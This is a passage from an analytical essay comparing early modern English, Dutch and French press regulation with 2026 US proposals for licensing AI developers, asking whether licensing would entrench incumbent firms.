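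The law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench incumbents. His account of the English press covers the censors, the Star Chamber and the limit on printers, but not the patents. He explains the controls as the Crown's defence of its own power, so the incumbent is the king, not a business. A modern Mississippi law that he also discusses is more relevant. After the state required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. The law seems to have favoured the large platforms even though it didn't cap the number of platforms or give any of them an exclusive right.

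### Cinar's four patterns

The fullest comparison comes from Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University. Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, follows English law on printing from the 1470s to the Statute of Anne and finds four patterns:

- The authorities supported the new technology until it threatened their interests.
- Regulation often grew out of dealings between interest groups.
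- When those groups formed an alliance, it took a disruptive outside event to correct the results.
- Economic power determined who influenced the rules.

The first two fit the record well. An Act of 1484 exempted foreign printers and booksellers from new restrictions on foreign traders, and Parliament withdrew the exemption in 1534. But the 1534 Act also protected English bookbinders from foreign competition, so the government's fears were not the only reason for the change.

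The third pattern is weaker. The crisis of 1641 ended the Star Chamber's controls, but Parliament restored many of them within two years. Licensing lapsed in 1695, six years after the last revolution, in an ordinary parliamentary dispute over an expiring law. Carnan broke the almanac monopoly through a court case in 1775, after the period Cinar covers.

Economic power explains a good deal, but even rich Stationers sometimes failed to get the rules they wanted. They asked for a cap on master printers in 1604 and waited 33 years for it, and in 1695 they failed to save the licensing law that had protected their titles.

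One of two lessons Cinar draws from these patterns is that influencing regulation required both economic power and a direct stake in the technology. Locke doesn't fit this lesson well, because he had no money in the book trade, yet the Commons took up many of his complaints. He did have a friend in Parliament, which may have helped him as much as a financial stake would have.

The other lesson is that avoiding monopoly and censorship required a diverse range of interests to take part. This is sensible, but diversity alone did not help outsiders much. The court, the bishops, the Company and the journeymen all objected to Clarke's bill of 1695, which would have opened the trade. The universities had a say in the almanac business and took an annual payment to stay out of it. Adding people to a negotiation protects newcomers only if some of those people would lose from a monopoly, as book buyers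 would have. In AI, business customers might fill that role, but start-ups that have not yet been founded can't take part.

Cinar calls the Stationers' case a "heuristic lens" for spotting recurring patterns and says he is not proposing prescriptive solutions. He relies mainly on secondary sources and does not assume that early modern governments enforced their laws consistently. In McGill's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), he goes further and says history suggests that involving many stakeholders is "essential" to avoid monopolisation. The history of one country's press is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

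### What one precedent can prove

People who oppose a policy tend to look for precedents that went badly. Dickinson's historical examples, including the press, magazines, novels and comic books, are all cases where he thinks society overreacted. Someone defending AI licences could choose aircraft certification instead.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters how a case was chosen. Suppose licensing entrenches incumbents in either 80 per cent of industries or 20 per cent, and a legislator thinks the two equally likely. If he picks one licensed industry at random and finds that licensing entrenched incumbents there, he should become 80 per cent confident that the higher rate is correct. If an opponent of licensing instead searches ten industries and reports the worst, he should become only about 53 per cent confident, because such a search would find at least one case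 of entrenchment 89 per cent of the time even if the true rate were 20 per cent.

The Stationers' case therefore can't show that licensing usually entrenches incumbents. It can show that a government can protect a group of producers while policing a technology, and it gives some idea of the conditions that made this possible. English history is more informative than most single precedents because the controls were not all introduced and removed at the same time.

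Parliament ran licensing from 1643 to 1662 without capping the number of master printers, and the trade grew past the old limit of twenty. The Company's monopoly on almanacs lasted eighty years after licensing ended. Even after that monopoly ended, stamp duty kept most small publishers out of the almanac market.

These comparisons suggest that the cap, the exclusive rights and the duty did most to protect incumbents, but they don't rule out that the censor helped. Enforcement between 1643 and 1662 was patchy, and a strict censor might have held back new printers even without a cap. The rush of new newspapers in 1695 also suggests that censorship had kept newcomers out.

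### The Dutch Republic and France

A state could censor books without a powerful national guild. The Dutch Republic, where Sparke bought many of his Bibles, had neither a national company of printers nor a national cap on printing houses. Its cities governed the trade, and Amsterdam's booksellers belonged to the same guild as its painters until 1662. The authorities granted exclusive rights to particular books, usually for a fixed number of years. They also banned books, but mostly after publication, and some cities enforced the bans more strictly than others. Spinoza's *Theological-Political Treatise*, which challenged the authority of the clergy, came out in Amsterdam in 1670, but the province of Holland did not formally ban it until 1674.

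Supporters of AI licensing could cite the Dutch as evidence that a government can regulate a technology without giving a guild control of the trade. But the Dutch controls were loose, and a licence that developers could ignore for four years would satisfy few people who are worried about biological weapons.

French kings wanted tighter control, and their system looked more like England's. Paris had a guild of printers and booksellers that helped police the trade, and an edict of 1686 limited the city to 36 printers. A French royal privilege usually combined the censor's approval and the exclusive right to a book in one document, so permission to publish a book often came with a monopoly on it. Officials could also grant a simple permission without exclusive rights, which is much closer to what the American AI proposals would offer.

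Three countries are too few to establish a rule, and the Dutch trade also benefited from rich cities and a decentralised government. Still, the two monarchies that tried hardest to examine books before publication also limited the number of printers. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's suspicion that approval regulation may work only in an industry with few firms.

### The two systems compared

The table compares the press under the 1637 decree with the main proposals for American AI legislation and with what the government and the companies did in 2026.

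| Feature | English press, 1637 | Statutory AI proposals | Arrangements of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on numbers | Present: twenty master printers | Absent | Absent |
| Exclusive rights | Present: patents and the Register | Absent | Absent |
| Enforcement by the trade | Present: Wardens and master printers made searches | Partly present: some plans use private evaluators | Partly present: companies promised internal controls and outside auditors |
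| Control of texts | Present | Mostly absent | Not an official aim |
| Control of capabilities | Absent | Present | Present |
| High cost of production | Absent: journeymen could open shops when the law let them | Present at the frontier, not for cheaper models | Same |
| Independent legal checks | Mostly absent: no appeal against a censor's refusal | Present: federal courts | Weak in practice: companies negotiated |

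Some recent proposals don't fit neatly in the middle column. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026, would require Congress to approve every AI company worth $1 billion or more. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

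This is the American plan closest to the Stuart system. A company that needs a vote of Congress to stay in business depends on political favour as well as its safety record, and a start-up might need a charter from its first day. The framework has not yet defined "AI company", so it is unclear which companies it would cover. But it also includes rules to restrain incumbents. No company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and one that used its dominance to suppress competitors could be broken up. The Stuart governments, by contrast, let leading Stationers both hold patents and search for people who infringed them.

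The FRONTIER Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan resembles the Stationers' monopoly much less. It would license the independent organisations that assess AI developers, not the developers themselves, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk". The details may change, since Trahan was reworking the bill in November, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

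The audit requirements in an earlier draft from the same two members would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Such an expiry date looks valuable in light of English history. Press licensing ended because Parliament had to keep renewing a temporary Act, whereas the almanac patent had no end date.

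Proposals also differ in what the government would judge. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. If such a law required a licence, the licence would resemble a master printer's place, except that the number of licences would not be limited. Zhang, by contrast, describes a proposal under which a company would have to show that its AI service was sufficiently fair and accurate before offering it. An official assessing accuracy would have to judge the content of a model's output, which is close to a censor's job. Whether the old arguments for a free press also apply to dangerous capabilities is a separate question.

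Informal control leaves more room for censorship than most of the bills do. After the administration's intervention over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warned that officials might be tempted to shape how models describe the world. The Commerce Department cited national security when it acted against Anthropic. But when no statute limits what officials can ask for, a company that needs their goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

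### How well the comparison holds

The comparison is most convincing on politics. The patent holders of 1586 argued that the state was safer with printers it knew. A government that fears AI could easily reach the same view about the handful of companies whose staff and models it already knows. Those companies can offer testing, information and cooperation in return for rules that suit them, while smaller developers have much less to offer.

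The Stationers' privileges also grew over time, and the cap of twenty master printers came eighty years after the charter. A critic can reasonably say that a later AI licensing law might cap the number of developers even if the first did not. But the English cap came from the Star Chamber, a court that took its authority from the king. An American agency would need a statute that allowed it to impose a cap, and excluded developers could sue.

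The comparison is weaker because the Stationers made most of their protected income from exclusive rights, which nobody is proposing for AI. The English trade was also protected from foreign competition. The decree of 1637 banned imports of books in English, and smugglers who got round such bans took a risk. American AI developers, by contrast, compete with Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download. A licensing requirement that applied only to American companies would leave those competitors in place, and could even help them. Licensing would help the leading American firms much more if the government also kept foreign models out, and Hassabis's plan could keep out any that failed its tests.

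The comparison also depends on the cost of entry. A London journeyman could hope to raise the money for a press, so the law was often his main obstacle. His closest equivalent in AI is a developer of cheap models, who can afford to train one but perhaps not to get it licensed. The Stationers' history is therefore more relevant to a licensing law whose threshold is low or outdated enough to cover such models than to one that covers only a few billion-dollar models.
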